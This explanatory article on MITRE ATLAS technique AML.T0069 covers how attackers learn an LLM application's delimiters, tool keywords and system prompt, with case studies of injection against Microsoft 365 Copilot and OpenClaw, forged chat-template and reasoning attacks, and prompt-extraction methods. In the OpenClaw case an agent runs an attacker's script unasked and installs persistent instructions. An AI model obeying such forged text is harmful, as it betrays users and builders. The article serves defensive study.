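# How attackers discover an LLM application's delimiters, keywords and system prompt: MITRE ATLAS technique AML.T0069

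## What does ATLAS mean by discovering LLM system information?

"Discover LLM System Information" (AML.T0069) is an attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. Companies and developers who build products around a large language model (LLM), a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it, add instructions, labels and function names that customers normally never see. An attacker who learns them knows something about how the product works internally, and may be able to write malicious input that fits it better.

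### How an application assembles its input

Suppose a kitchenware shop puts a chat assistant on its website. The assistant is an LLM application, meaning the model together with the code that assembles its input and handles its output. When a customer types a question about a cracked kettle, the code builds a much longer text around the question before sending it to the model.

| Part of the input | Who writes it | In the shop's case |
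|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The application's builder | Help customers with their orders. Pass any refund above £50 to a member of staff. |
| Tool definitions | The application's builder | Two functions, `look_up_order` and `issue_refund`, each with a line on what it does |
| Retrieved document | Whoever wrote the page | The shop's returns policy, between two rows of equals signs |
| User message | The customer | My kettle arrived cracked. Can I send it back? |

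The system prompt holds the builder's standing instructions. The tool definitions list the functions the model can call. If the model outputs the instruction keyword `issue_refund` in the agreed format with an order number, code outside the model recognises the name and issues the refund. The code found the returns policy by searching the shop's help pages for text relevant to the question, then added it to the input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

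Two kinds of marking separate the parts. The shop's developer chose the rows of equals signs as a delimiter, a string of characters that shows where one part ends and another begins. Customers can type these ordinary characters too. The company that made the model chose the role markers. Its chat template, a fixed pattern for turning a conversation into one text, puts a role marker in front of each part to label it as system, user or tool output. Role markers are usually special tokens, which are reserved items in the model's vocabulary that it was trained to treat as structure. Carefully written code stops a customer's typing from turning into special tokens, but a row of equals signs has no such protection unless the developer adds a filter.

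The code then splits the whole text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as "a single continuous stream of tokens". The roles in that stream are ranked, with system prompts above user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than commands. But the model learned this ranking from training examples, and it has no built-in mechanism that stops a sentence in the returns policy from working as an order.

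Ye and colleagues tested how closely models follow role tags. They put identical passages of ordinary web text inside each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage was in. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct tags and at 83% with no tags. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%, so its style had outweighed its tag. That is one conversation in one model, but they found a similar pattern in other models, where text in the style of a user still registered mostly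 as user text inside tool tags.

This gives an attacker a reason to study an application's markings, because text that imitates a soft boundary might be mistaken for a real one. It also raises doubt about whether the attacker needs the exact characters, since sounding like the user may often be enough.

### The technique and its three sub-techniques

MITRE is an American non-profit that also maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE built ATLAS because traditional security models do not fully cover the attack paths that AI introduces. ATLAS has three levels. A tactic is the attacker's goal, a technique is a way to reach it, and a sub-technique is a specific form of a technique.

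In the 2026.07 release of MITRE ATLAS (2026), AML.T0069 broadly covers adversaries who want to learn about a model's "system information". That can mean the whole system prompt, characters that the model treats as special, or keywords that reveal which functions it can use. MITRE says adversaries can use this knowledge to understand what the system can do and to craft malicious prompts.

According to ATLAS, the attacker may find the information in a configuration file that contains the system instructions, or may draw it out by interacting with the model. In the shop's case, the developer might leave the assistant's settings in a public code repository, or a customer might get the assistant to describe its instructions. The file contains the exact text, whereas the model generates its reply and may paraphrase the instructions or invent some. The conversation is stored in the shop's chat logs,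 but the shop may never find out that a stranger read the file.

The first sub-technique, AML.T0069.000 or Special Character Sets, covers delimiters and other special characters. MITRE's example is RAG applications, where delimiters separate the retrieved context from the user's prompt. An attacker can later use them "to confuse or manipulate the large language model into misbehaving". In the shop's case, the attacker would add text containing a row of equals signs, so that the model thinks the returns policy has ended early and reads what follows as something other than the policy. Security researchers have used an application's own markings in this general way against Microsoft 365 Copilot.

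AML.T0069.001, System Instruction Keywords, covers words with special meaning to the model, "such as function names or object names". MITRE says attackers can use these words to confuse the model and to make it call the plugins it has access to. "Plugin" is an older word for a tool. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), MITRE renamed the technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025, but the keyword definition kept the old term. In the shop, the keyword an attacker would want is `issue_refund`.

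AML.T0069.002, System Prompt, covers the instructions that the system's builder provides. According to MITRE, attackers seek these instructions so they can learn the system's capabilities and get around its guardrails. Sometimes knowing the instructions is enough to get around a guardrail. For example, a customer who knows about the £50 threshold can claim £49 and avoid dealing with staff.

ATLAS places this technique under the tactic Discovery, in which the adversary is trying to "figure out your AI environment". The tactic corresponds to one of the same name in ATT&CK, and its description is still written for an intruder who has already broken into a network and is exploring it with the operating system's own tools. That description fits the configuration-file route reasonably well, but it fits a public chat window less well because a customer can use one without breaking into anything.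 ATLAS has a separate tactic, Reconnaissance, for gathering information to plan an attack. It includes a similar technique, Gather RAG-Indexed Targets, which an attacker can also carry out by questioning the application, so the line between the two tactics is not strict for LLM applications.

MITRE created the entry and its sub-techniques on 12 March 2025, along with several other entries about LLMs and RAG. One of these, False RAG Entry Injection, builds directly on T0069. In it, the adversary "may use discovered system keywords" to learn how to make a model treat planted content as a retrieved document. Together, the entries from that day describe a plausible sequence in which an attacker learns an application's conventions, forges a document that follows them and places it where the application will retrieve it.

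The file lists T0069 as last modified on 27 May 2026. Most techniques in the file have that date, so a bulk edit is more likely than a rewrite of this entry. MITRE now publishes ATLAS monthly, so the wording may change again after 2026.07.

MITRE ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity rating, which it defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has been effective in a red-team exercise (a test in which people attack a system with its owner's consent) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. AML.T0069 and its three sub-techniques are rated "Demonstrated". The rating does not measure how often a technique works or how much an attacker gains from it.

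### Where the entry overlaps with others

Four other techniques are closely related to T0069. Two cover much the same act, and in the other two, the attacker uses what they learned.

| Technique | Tactic | Created | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0069, Discover LLM System Information | Discovery | March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| T0056, Extract LLM System Prompt | Exfiltration | October 2023 | Feasible |
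| T0084, Discover AI Agent Configuration | Discovery | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| T0065, LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development | March 2025 | Realized |
| T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | Execution | October 2023 | Realized |

Extract LLM System Prompt (T0056) is the hardest to tell apart from T0069.002. The attacker obtains the same text by the same two routes, a configuration file or a conversation with the model, but the motive differs. MITRE ATLAS places T0056 under Exfiltration, the tactic for stealing data, because a system prompt can be part of a provider's competitive advantage and therefore valuable intellectual property. A rival shop that copies the kitchenware assistant's prompt fits T0056, and a fraudster who wants to know the refund threshold fits T0069.002. This distinction is imperfect, because MITRE's description of Exfiltration also includes data stolen "for use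 in staging future operations", which is the fraudster's purpose.

The ratings are harder to reconcile. MITRE rates T0069.002 "Demonstrated" and T0056 only "Feasible", yet anyone who discovers the full system prompt of a realistic application has also extracted it. MITRE probably rates the evidence it has filed under each entry, and filed the demonstrations under T0069. The ATLAS website has a maturity filter, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats. A security team that uses it to hide everything rated "Feasible" will still see T0069.002 but not T0056, and would be wrong to conclude that system prompts are still stolen only in the laboratory.

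Discover AI Agent Configuration (T0084) overlaps with the keyword sub-technique (T0069.001). An AI agent is an LLM application that can take actions through tools, and T0084 applies only to agents, while T0069 applies to generative AI more widely. The attacker may open the agent's configuration files or dashboard, or ask the agent what tools it has. One sub-technique of T0084, Tool Definitions, covers finding out which tools an agent can use and therefore what it can reach, such as a document store or an outgoing mailbox. A workable distinction is to put what the agent can do under T0084, such as a shop assistant's ability to pay refunds, and the function's name, `issue_refund`, under T0069.001. A single reply from the assistant could easily reveal both.

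The other two entries cover what attackers do once they know something about the target. In LLM Prompt Crafting, adversaries use "acquired knowledge" of the target system to write prompts that get past its defences, and revise them until they work consistently. In LLM Prompt Injection, they use text to make a model follow their instructions in place of those it was given. The attacker can type the text as a user (direct injection) or get it to the model in content that the model reads, such as a web page or a retrieved document (indirect injection). ATLAS has a third form, triggered injection, which takes effect when a user action or an event in the victim's environment sets it off. MITRE rates both techniques "Realized", so attackers have used them in real incidents. Those attackers had not necessarily discovered delimiters, keywords or a system prompt first, because knowledge of a target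 can be as slight as knowing which model it runs on.

The order can also vary. According to MITRE's description of T0056, attackers extract system prompts through prompt injection, and its entry on jailbreaks (ways of making a model ignore its safety rules) lists T0069 among the things a jailbreak can reveal. An attacker may inject a prompt to learn how the application is built, then use the answer to write a better injection.

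Suppose the shop's logs show a customer persuading the assistant to print its system prompt. The method is direct prompt injection, T0051.000. Whether the result is T0069.002 or T0056 depends on why the customer wanted the text, which an analyst can rarely tell from a chat log. If a suspicious refund claim follows, T0069.002 is the better fit. If nothing follows, it is sensible to record both numbers. It is also sensible to search incident records under both, because a count under T0056 alone will miss every case that another analyst filed as discovery. If the customer found the prompt in a public repository, T0051 does not apply, since nobody injected anything.

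## How do attackers learn delimiters and keywords, and what do they do with them?

Attackers can learn an application's delimiters and keywords by questioning the application or by reading its files, and ATLAS has a case study of each method. In 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity got Microsoft 365 Copilot to print parts of its own input. In February 2026, researchers at HiddenLayer, another security company, got the delimiters and keywords of an AI agent called OpenClaw from its public code repository.

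### Zenity's exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses RAG to answer an employee's questions from company files, emails and Teams messages. Zenity set out to make Copilot give an employee false bank details for another company, so that a payment would go to the attacker. MITRE ATLAS records the exercise as AML.CS0026, in steps S00 to S13.

Zenity first found that Copilot indexes every email an inbox receives, whether or not the recipient opens it (S00), so an outsider could get text to the model by sending an email. The researchers also had access to Copilot themselves (S01), so they could experiment with it.

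Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's RAG System* (July 2024) describes how a researcher then looked for the markings (S02). The researcher asked Copilot to summarise a file, which forced the application to fetch it, and then to repeat the surrounding input as a word game. Most replies were nonsense. After tens of runs of almost the same request, one reply contained the file's text, title, type and time of last modification, and the type and time were correct. To check that Copilot had not made up the layout, the researcher built a second request around a term from that reply. Copilot then printed the label "Snippet" directly before the file's contents.

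The researcher next found two keywords (S03). One was `search_enterprise`, the function Copilot calls to search company data. The other was `EmailMessage`, the type that marks a search result as an email. According to Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages*, the researcher found the second by repeating the file trick with an email.

Zenity now had enough to write the malicious email. The researchers wrote text that Copilot would retrieve when someone asked for the company's bank details (S04) and refined the instructions by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot (S05). They sent the email to the victim (S06), hiding the malicious part from human readers (S07). Once Copilot had indexed the email, it could take effect every time someone asked a question that made Copilot retrieve it (S08).

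| What Zenity learned | Sub-technique in ATLAS | Where Zenity found it | Use in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label before retrieved text | T0069.000 | Copilot's replies | Passes off part of the email as a document extract (S09) |
| Citation format | T0069.000 | Network traffic | Makes the answer cite the email (S12) |
| `search_enterprise` | T0069.001 | Extracted system prompt | Addresses Copilot and steers its search (S11) |
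| `EmailMessage` | T0069.001 | Copilot's replies | Tells Copilot which search result to use (S11, S12) |

Step S09 is the False RAG Entry Injection technique, AML.T0071. MITRE says the label makes the text after it look like an extract from a real document, which gives the false bank details some authority. Zenity says instead that if the email contains an imitation of a labelled extract, Copilot may treat the extract as finished and the remaining text as instructions. Both effects could occur in the same email, with the bank details inside the fake extract and the instructions outside it.

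Those orders took effect when Copilot retrieved the email (S10). They were to rely on this one email and ignore whatever else `search_enterprise` returned (S11), and to cite the email in the normal format so that the answer looked properly sourced (S12). Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* also lists a demonstration in which Copilot gave altered bank details while citing the original files, which would be harder for an employee to spot. The last step, financial harm (S13), is hypothetical because it depends on a victim making the transfer.

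### What Zenity's own account adds

The ATLAS case has no step for system prompt extraction (T0069.002), although Zenity had already extracted a large part of Copilot's system prompt. Zenity Labs' *Stealing Copilot's System Prompt* identifies `search_enterprise` in that extracted text. MITRE attributes the discovery to probing Copilot and examining its responses, which is broadly true but omits that the extraction came first. Anyone counting ATLAS cases to judge how often attackers use extracted system prompts would miss this one.

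MITRE also attributes the citation format to probing, but Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* traces it to a hidden field in the messages that Copilot's servers send to the user's device. Anyone who inspects their own network traffic can read such a field, with no risk that the model invented it.

Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection*, from August 2024, shows most clearly how much each discovery helped. The researcher tried to get Copilot to print emojis instead of an answer, which was a harmless goal. A document with the forged label achieved this when the question was about katanas, but when the question was about a company's bank details, Copilot gave the correct details from the real file. Addressing Copilot by name in the instructions solved that problem, but Microsoft sometimes blocked the reply. The researcher then replaced the name with `search_enterprise`, which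 still made clear whom the instructions were for, and blocking was no longer an obstacle.

So the label alone was not enough, and the keyword mainly served as a substitute for Copilot's name in this test. The evidence is weak, though, because Zenity Labs gives no success rates and the researcher changed the wording as well as the keywords between attempts.

Zenity presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, said the company was working with Microsoft on everything in the talk, according to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*. *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response welcomed the findings. The article describes the attacks as proofs of concept, with no sign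 that criminals were widely using Copilot this way.

Microsoft (2025) later described a layered defence against indirect injection that combines tools for detecting malicious prompts with data governance, user consent and fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data. None of these layers requires the delimiters to stay secret. Researchers have continued to find flaws in the Copilot products. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a set of them, identified as CVE-2026-24299, that Microsoft has patched. Conversation also remains a way to learn about Copilot. PC Gamer's *Copilot was bamboozled into revealing how to hack itself, security researchers claim* covers a flaw, now fixed, that let researchers at Varonis continue a conversation with Copilot until its replies revealed its own weaknesses.

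### Why a forged boundary can pass for a real one

A model receives its input as a list of numbers, one for each token, and each special token has its own number. If the application's code treats a customer's message strictly as ordinary text, typing the characters of a special token produces several ordinary tokens that spell it, so the model doesn't receive the real marker's number. The code can also delete the characters. According to *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), forged special tokens used to be highly effective, but most recent providers filter them out.

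A plain-text delimiter has no reserved token ID, so the word "Snippet" produces the same tokens whether it comes from Microsoft's code or a stranger's email. The model can distinguish the two only by context.

The forgery does not have to be exact, either. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. They wrapped the command in 212 templates, some of which labelled it in plain words as text from the user, while others used chat headers from other companies' models. Across 1,000 attempts, they used the classifier they had trained on role tags to measure how strongly the command registered as user text inside the model. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group. Templates that labelled the command as user text made up 24% of the total but accounted for all of the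 top 5% of scores.

An attacker can write "this is from the user" without discovering anything about the target. If that works nearly as well as copying the target's markers exactly, T0069.000 matters less than its place in the catalogue suggests. Ye and colleagues did not directly compare the two, but research on chat templates comes closer to doing so.

### Forged role markers and chat templates

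Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, showed how much depended on the template in an earlier generation of models. They wrote a normal one-turn input as

b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where b and e mark the beginning and end of a turn, r₁ is the user's role, m is the message, r₂ is the assistant's role and ⊕ joins the pieces. The model writes its reply after r₂. In a "message overflow" attack, the attacker adds the first words of a compliant reply after r₂, and the model continues as if it had already agreed. In a "format mismatch" attack, the attacker changes the markers or leaves them out, so that the input no longer resembles the conversations on which the model learned to refuse.

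The researchers tried both attacks on eight models with 520 harmful requests, and used another model to judge whether each reply was harmful. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Plain request | All markers removed | Forged start of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 66.0% |
| Claude-3 | 0.0% | Not possible through its interface | 48.1% |

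Replacing Llama-3's template with OpenAI's had almost no effect, with 0.2% of replies judged harmful. The model kept refusing under the different template, and its refusals failed only when there was no template or the attacker wrote the start of the reply.

These attacks have become less effective. *MetaBreak* (2025) found that ChatBug was less effective than expected against online LLM services. *MetaBreak*'s own attack still relies on special tokens, but if a service removes them, the attacker substitutes the ordinary tokens with the most similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model). A filter that looks for exact reserved strings will not catch these substitutes.

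Both of those works concern jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested indirect injection in agents by wrapping malicious text in the target model's own chat template, so that a tool's output seemed to contain higher-ranking messages. This raised the attack success rate for every model tested on two benchmarks. A fake conversation designed to persuade the agent had an average success rate of 13.8% as plain text, and 45.6% across most models when it also imitated the template. Grok-2 showed only minor gains, which *ChatInject* links to that model's template having little more than a light separator between roles. The difference between the results with and without the template is the best evidence here that knowing a particular model's markers helps an attacker.

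Style can have a similar effect without any markers. In an attack Ye and colleagues call CoT Forgery, the attacker adds text that imitates the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before answering. They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. Ordinary jailbreaks and plain requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, success rates exceeded 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 family. In a separate test with agents, a standard injection hidden in a web page succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Forged reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%.

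The argument in the forged reasoning made little difference. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers needed examples of how each target reasons to write the forgeries, and ATLAS's definition of T0069 does not include this kind of knowledge.

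Attackers rarely need to discover the template of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Jiang and colleagues note that these templates are often public, and developers need them to run the models properly. An attacker might still have to discover whatever the application's builder added, such as the kitchenware shop's rows of equals signs or the name `issue_refund`. If the application is also open source, those additions are public too.

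### HiddenLayer's exercise against OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer, where it can browse the web and execute commands. Its system prompt defines control sequences, which are plain-text tags that mark things such as the model's reasoning and its final answer. According to MITRE ATLAS's record of the exercise (AML.CS0051), HiddenLayer's researchers found these tags in configuration files from OpenClaw's public repository, so they did not need to question the agent.

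They then put an injection on a web page and had a user ask OpenClaw to summarise the page. The injected text imitated the end of a tool's output, then a user's message approving a command, then the model's own reasoning in favour of running it. OpenClaw downloaded and ran the attackers' script without asking the user. The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw copies into its system prompt at the start of every chat. From then on, the agent would check the attackers' server for new tasks every 30 minutes, or whenever the user greeted it.

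McCauley and colleagues say the control sequences made the attack more reliable and let them use a much simpler injection, but don't report success rates with and without them. The attack may not have needed exact copies of the sequences. The opening reasoning tag in the injection that MITRE reproduces has a stray letter, which is either a typo in the record or a misspelling that the model accepted.

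MITRE (2026) calls the markings "control tokens" in its own investigation of OpenClaw, which could suggest that they were special tokens. HiddenLayer distinguishes them from special tokens, which providers generally filter, whereas OpenClaw let most of its plain-text sequences through in web content. The line between MITRE's sub-techniques is also unclear in this case. MITRE lists the angle brackets under T0069.000 and the complete control sequences under T0069.001, although its definition of T0069.001 gives function and object names as examples. As in the Copilot case, MITRE lists no T0069.002 step, even though the sequences come from the system prompt.

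The forged boundaries got the command accepted, but much of the damage came from OpenClaw's permissions. The agent could run commands on the whole system without approval and edit files that later became part of its own instructions.

### How well do defences protect the boundary?

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, is of little help so far. It connects attacks with countermeasures through entries called artifacts, and its pages for the two sub-techniques, *Special Character Sets* and *System Instruction Keywords*, list none. The research literature offers three main approaches.

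An application can filter special tokens and its own delimiters out of untrusted text. This takes little effort and stops exact copies, but it misses the substitute tokens described in *MetaBreak*, misspellings, and claims made in ordinary prose.

**Marking untrusted text.** Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, continuously signals to the model which text comes from outside. The application can place the text between random delimiters, insert a marker throughout it or encode it. If the delimiter changes with every request, discovering one is much less useful to an attacker because it won't work on later requests.

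OpenClaw uses a weaker form of spotlighting with fixed delimiters. McCauley and colleagues found that it removes exact copies of them from outside content but leaves near-copies, such as a version with an added slash. A simple injection with near-copies made the model ignore the user's request and run code. OpenClaw applies spotlighting only to certain sources, including pages fetched from the web, so the defence was probably active in the main attack and failed to stop it.

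Random delimiters would prevent this kind of copying. They would less clearly protect against forged reasoning or text that simply claims to come from the user, since neither depends on the delimiter. Encoding might protect better because it also disguises the text's style, but Ye and colleagues leave testing defences to future work.

Developers can also teach a model which parts of its input to follow. Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy (2024) trains models to prioritize instructions from some roles over others. StruQ (2024) separates instructions from data with reserved delimiters and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. SecAlign (2025) trains a model to prefer the response that follows the legitimate instruction over one that follows the injected one.

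Jiang and colleagues measured the effects of a related method, training on examples of the attack itself. They used Vicuna, the most vulnerable open model in their test. Before training, a fixed forged opening produced harmful replies to 89.4% of requests. After 20 rounds of training, this fell to 1.9%, while the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 6.28 to 6.02. However, they trained and tested on the same kinds of attack, so the result is little evidence that the method would stop a new kind of forgery.

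Later work casts doubt on trained defences in general, though it does not show how StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy compare. Ye and colleagues cite three such studies. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that human attackers often reached success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to separate roles can teach it shortcuts based on where text appears. Li and colleagues (2026) found that models detect injections through shallow cues such as matching words.

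Ye and colleagues conclude that models mostly memorise what attacks look like and do not reliably identify who wrote a text. Their agent results fit that explanation. Most of the models that almost always ignored a standard injection obeyed the same command in more than half of attempts when it came with forged reasoning. It is less certain that the explanation covers every kind of injection, because they examined the internals of only four models.

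Because forgeries can get past all three approaches, McCauley and colleagues also recommend limits outside the model, including user approval for tool calls. An approval step would have given OpenClaw's user a chance to stop the script, but users can be fooled too. In another MITRE ATLAS case, AML.CS0049, the coding agent Claude Code asked before running a malicious command, and the user approved it because the attacker's web address looked like the real one.

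## How can a hidden system prompt be recovered, and how well do defences work?

An attacker can often recover a hidden system prompt just by asking the model for it. By 2023, users had posted what they said were the prompts of Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat, but outsiders could not check them against the originals. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito therefore gave models prompts they already knew and measured how much of each prompt they could recover.

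### Asking for a repetition or a translation

The researchers wrote five short requests for the model to repeat its input, and used GPT-4 to generate 100 paraphrases of them. They tried the attack on 11 models with prompts from three collections. A prompt counted as recovered if the attacker's best guess contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. The average share of prompts recovered ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B to 95% for the largest Llama-2 model, and was 86% for GPT-4. Attacking one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than $1.

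None of these models had instructions to keep the prompt secret. Commercial products often did, so the researchers asked them to give their instructions in another language. Bing Chat's prompt barred it from discussing its instructions, and the attack failed in English but worked in Japanese. The researchers suspected that Microsoft was filtering out replies that contained the prompt's English text.

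### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model may invent its instructions, so an attacker who doesn't have the original can compare the responses to several differently worded requests. If the responses contain the same text, the model probably copied it from its input, because inventions tend to vary. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate from this agreement how much of the true prompt each extraction contained. For most of the models they examined, more than 90% of the extractions it rated highly were correct, compared with 80% for Alpaca-7B.

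They could also check their extractions from one commercial product, Claude 3, because a version of its system prompt was public. The extractions, made in several languages, closely matched the public version, except that all of them lacked the same three sentences and had the same extra one. Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime.

Agreement between repeated answers is still weaker evidence than a match with the original prompt. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, especially to a broad question about its principles, which it can answer from its training without any system prompt.

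### Optimised queries, ordinary answers and exposed settings

Handwritten requests work less well on some real applications. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, had a computer search for better ones. The attacker can't see inside the target, so the search runs on a "shadow" model that the attacker controls, with a set D of sample system prompts. It looks for a query q that minimises

L(q) = −Σ (1/nₚ) log Pr(p | p ⊕ q), summed over every prompt p in D

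where nₚ is the number of tokens in p. The probability is the chance that the model, given prompt p followed by the query, answers with p itself. A low value of L therefore means that the query makes the shadow model recite many different prompts.

It is difficult to find a query that makes a model recite its whole system prompt at once, so PLeak first optimises the query to produce the opening few tokens and then extends the target step by step. This helps because a model that has begun to recite a text tends to continue. The attacker then sends several optimised queries to the real application and keeps the text that the replies have in common.

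PLeak recovered the exact prompts of 68% of the 50 applications tested on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots. Handwritten queries from earlier work recovered 20%, far below the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured in the laboratory. Requiring an exact match explains part of the gap, but Zhang and colleagues' exact-match rate for GPT-4 was 63%. Laboratory results therefore probably overstated how easily handwritten queries worked on real products.

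An attacker can also recover a prompt without asking about it. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) introduced output2prompt, which sends only normal questions. A separate model, trained on many sets of answers and the prompts that produced them, generates a likely prompt from the target's answers. It worked on models it was not trained on, and the researchers also tested it on applications from OpenAI's GPT Store. The recovered prompt may differ in wording from the original but have much the same meaning, which is enough to copy the application.

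Attackers can sometimes get information about an application without going through the model. In January 2026, a security researcher found control interfaces for ClawdBot, later renamed OpenClaw, exposed on the public internet, with access to configuration that included credentials (MITRE ATLAS case AML.CS0048). The owner has to restrict access to the interface, because training the model to refuse and filtering the chat don't protect against this kind of exposure.

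### An agent that chooses its own questions

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent ask the questions. They had noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disclosed its own system prompt on request. Its subagents, which handle narrower tasks, refused at first to disclose theirs, but Claude Code persuaded them when the researchers told it to use an extraction strategy.

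Their system, JustAsk, has 14 techniques that take a single message and 14 patterns that span several. Some change the form of the request, for example by asking for a translation or a structured file. Others use persuasion, such as a claim of authority or a small request that leads to a larger one. The researchers designed all 28 in advance, and the agent learns which to use on each target. It favours the technique s with the highest value of

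r̄ₛ + √2 × √(ln N / nₛ)

where r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it and N is the total number of attempts. The second term is large for techniques that the agent has rarely used, so it keeps exploring.

In January 2026, the researchers ran JustAsk on 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, with up to 20 attempts per model. Most of the original prompts were secret, so the researchers judged success by how closely the extracted answers agreed with each other. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were when the agent repeated a technique and when it switched to another. They counted an extraction as successful if the two similarities averaged at least 0.7.

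By this measure, JustAsk succeeded on all 41 models. For 33 of them, it only had to ask the model once to reflect on its guidelines. It took an average of 4.8 turns on the 12 closed models, 2.4 on the 23 open-weight models and 1.3 on the six community-modified models. GPT-5.2-codex was among the hardest, and one successful sequence took 11 turns.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology" and that defenders should treat system prompts as effectively public.

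### Does the evidence support that conclusion?

The best evidence comes from cases where the researchers could compare JustAsk's output with a known prompt. A similarity of 1 between the two would mean their embeddings were identical.

| Target | Source of the true prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagent | Decompiled software | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Published by xAI | 0.89 |
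| Gemini CLI | Open-source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | Open-source code | 0.67 |
| Four models with test prompts and no defence | Written by the researchers | 0.72 on average |

These results show that JustAsk can recover much of a real prompt's content. But the researchers checked only one of the 41 models, Grok, against an officially published prompt, and they note that Grok discloses its instructions without resistance.

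The 100% success rate is much less informative. It falls to 73% at a threshold of 0.80 and 46% at 0.85. The researchers classed only 2% of the recovered prompts as verbatim and 68% as "weak semantic", which covers a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. Almost any modern assistant can produce such a description from its training. Developers who use a model through an API normally write the system prompt themselves, so some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to recover.

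Agreement scores can be misleading. StepFun's Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on the technique, but its agreement score was still 0.77, so it counted as a success. 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer at least once.

The test of defences has a similar problem. The researchers gave four models known prompts, which they had built from the generic principles recovered earlier. Similarity stayed above 0.5 even with the strongest protection, which they take to mean that substantial information still leaked. But a model that kept its prompt secret and described itself in the usual way might also score above 0.5, and the researchers give no baseline for such an answer. They also tested only defences written into the prompt, so their results don't show that other kinds would fail.

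A larger study gives better evidence that ordinary applications leak. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, sending each query ten times. They asked developers to confirm leaks where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers agreed. They found leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200 applications, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. All the leaked prompts revealed how the application worked, and 1.6% exposed secrets such as API keys. Most builders can therefore expect extraction to succeed against a typical application, although *Just Ask* does not show that secrecy is impossible.

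### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, this reduced the average similarity from 0.719 to 0.676 (6.0%). A much longer instruction that described all of JustAsk's techniques reduced it to 0.587 (18.4%). By contrast, *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that a short instruction largely degraded every attack tested, though none of those attacks was designed to get past a defence.

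In the study by Yang and colleagues, about 52% of the applications that leaked already had such an instruction. The instruction therefore often fails, but how often it helps is unknown because the comparable figure for applications that didn't leak is missing.

The researchers looked for a cause in attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes each new one. In three small open-weight models, successful attacks shifted attention from the defensive instruction to the attacker's query, starting with the first word of the reply. The query is closer in meaning to what the model is about to write, and the attention calculation turns that small advantage into a large one. This explanation is plausible, but attention patterns that accompany a leak do not prove what caused it.

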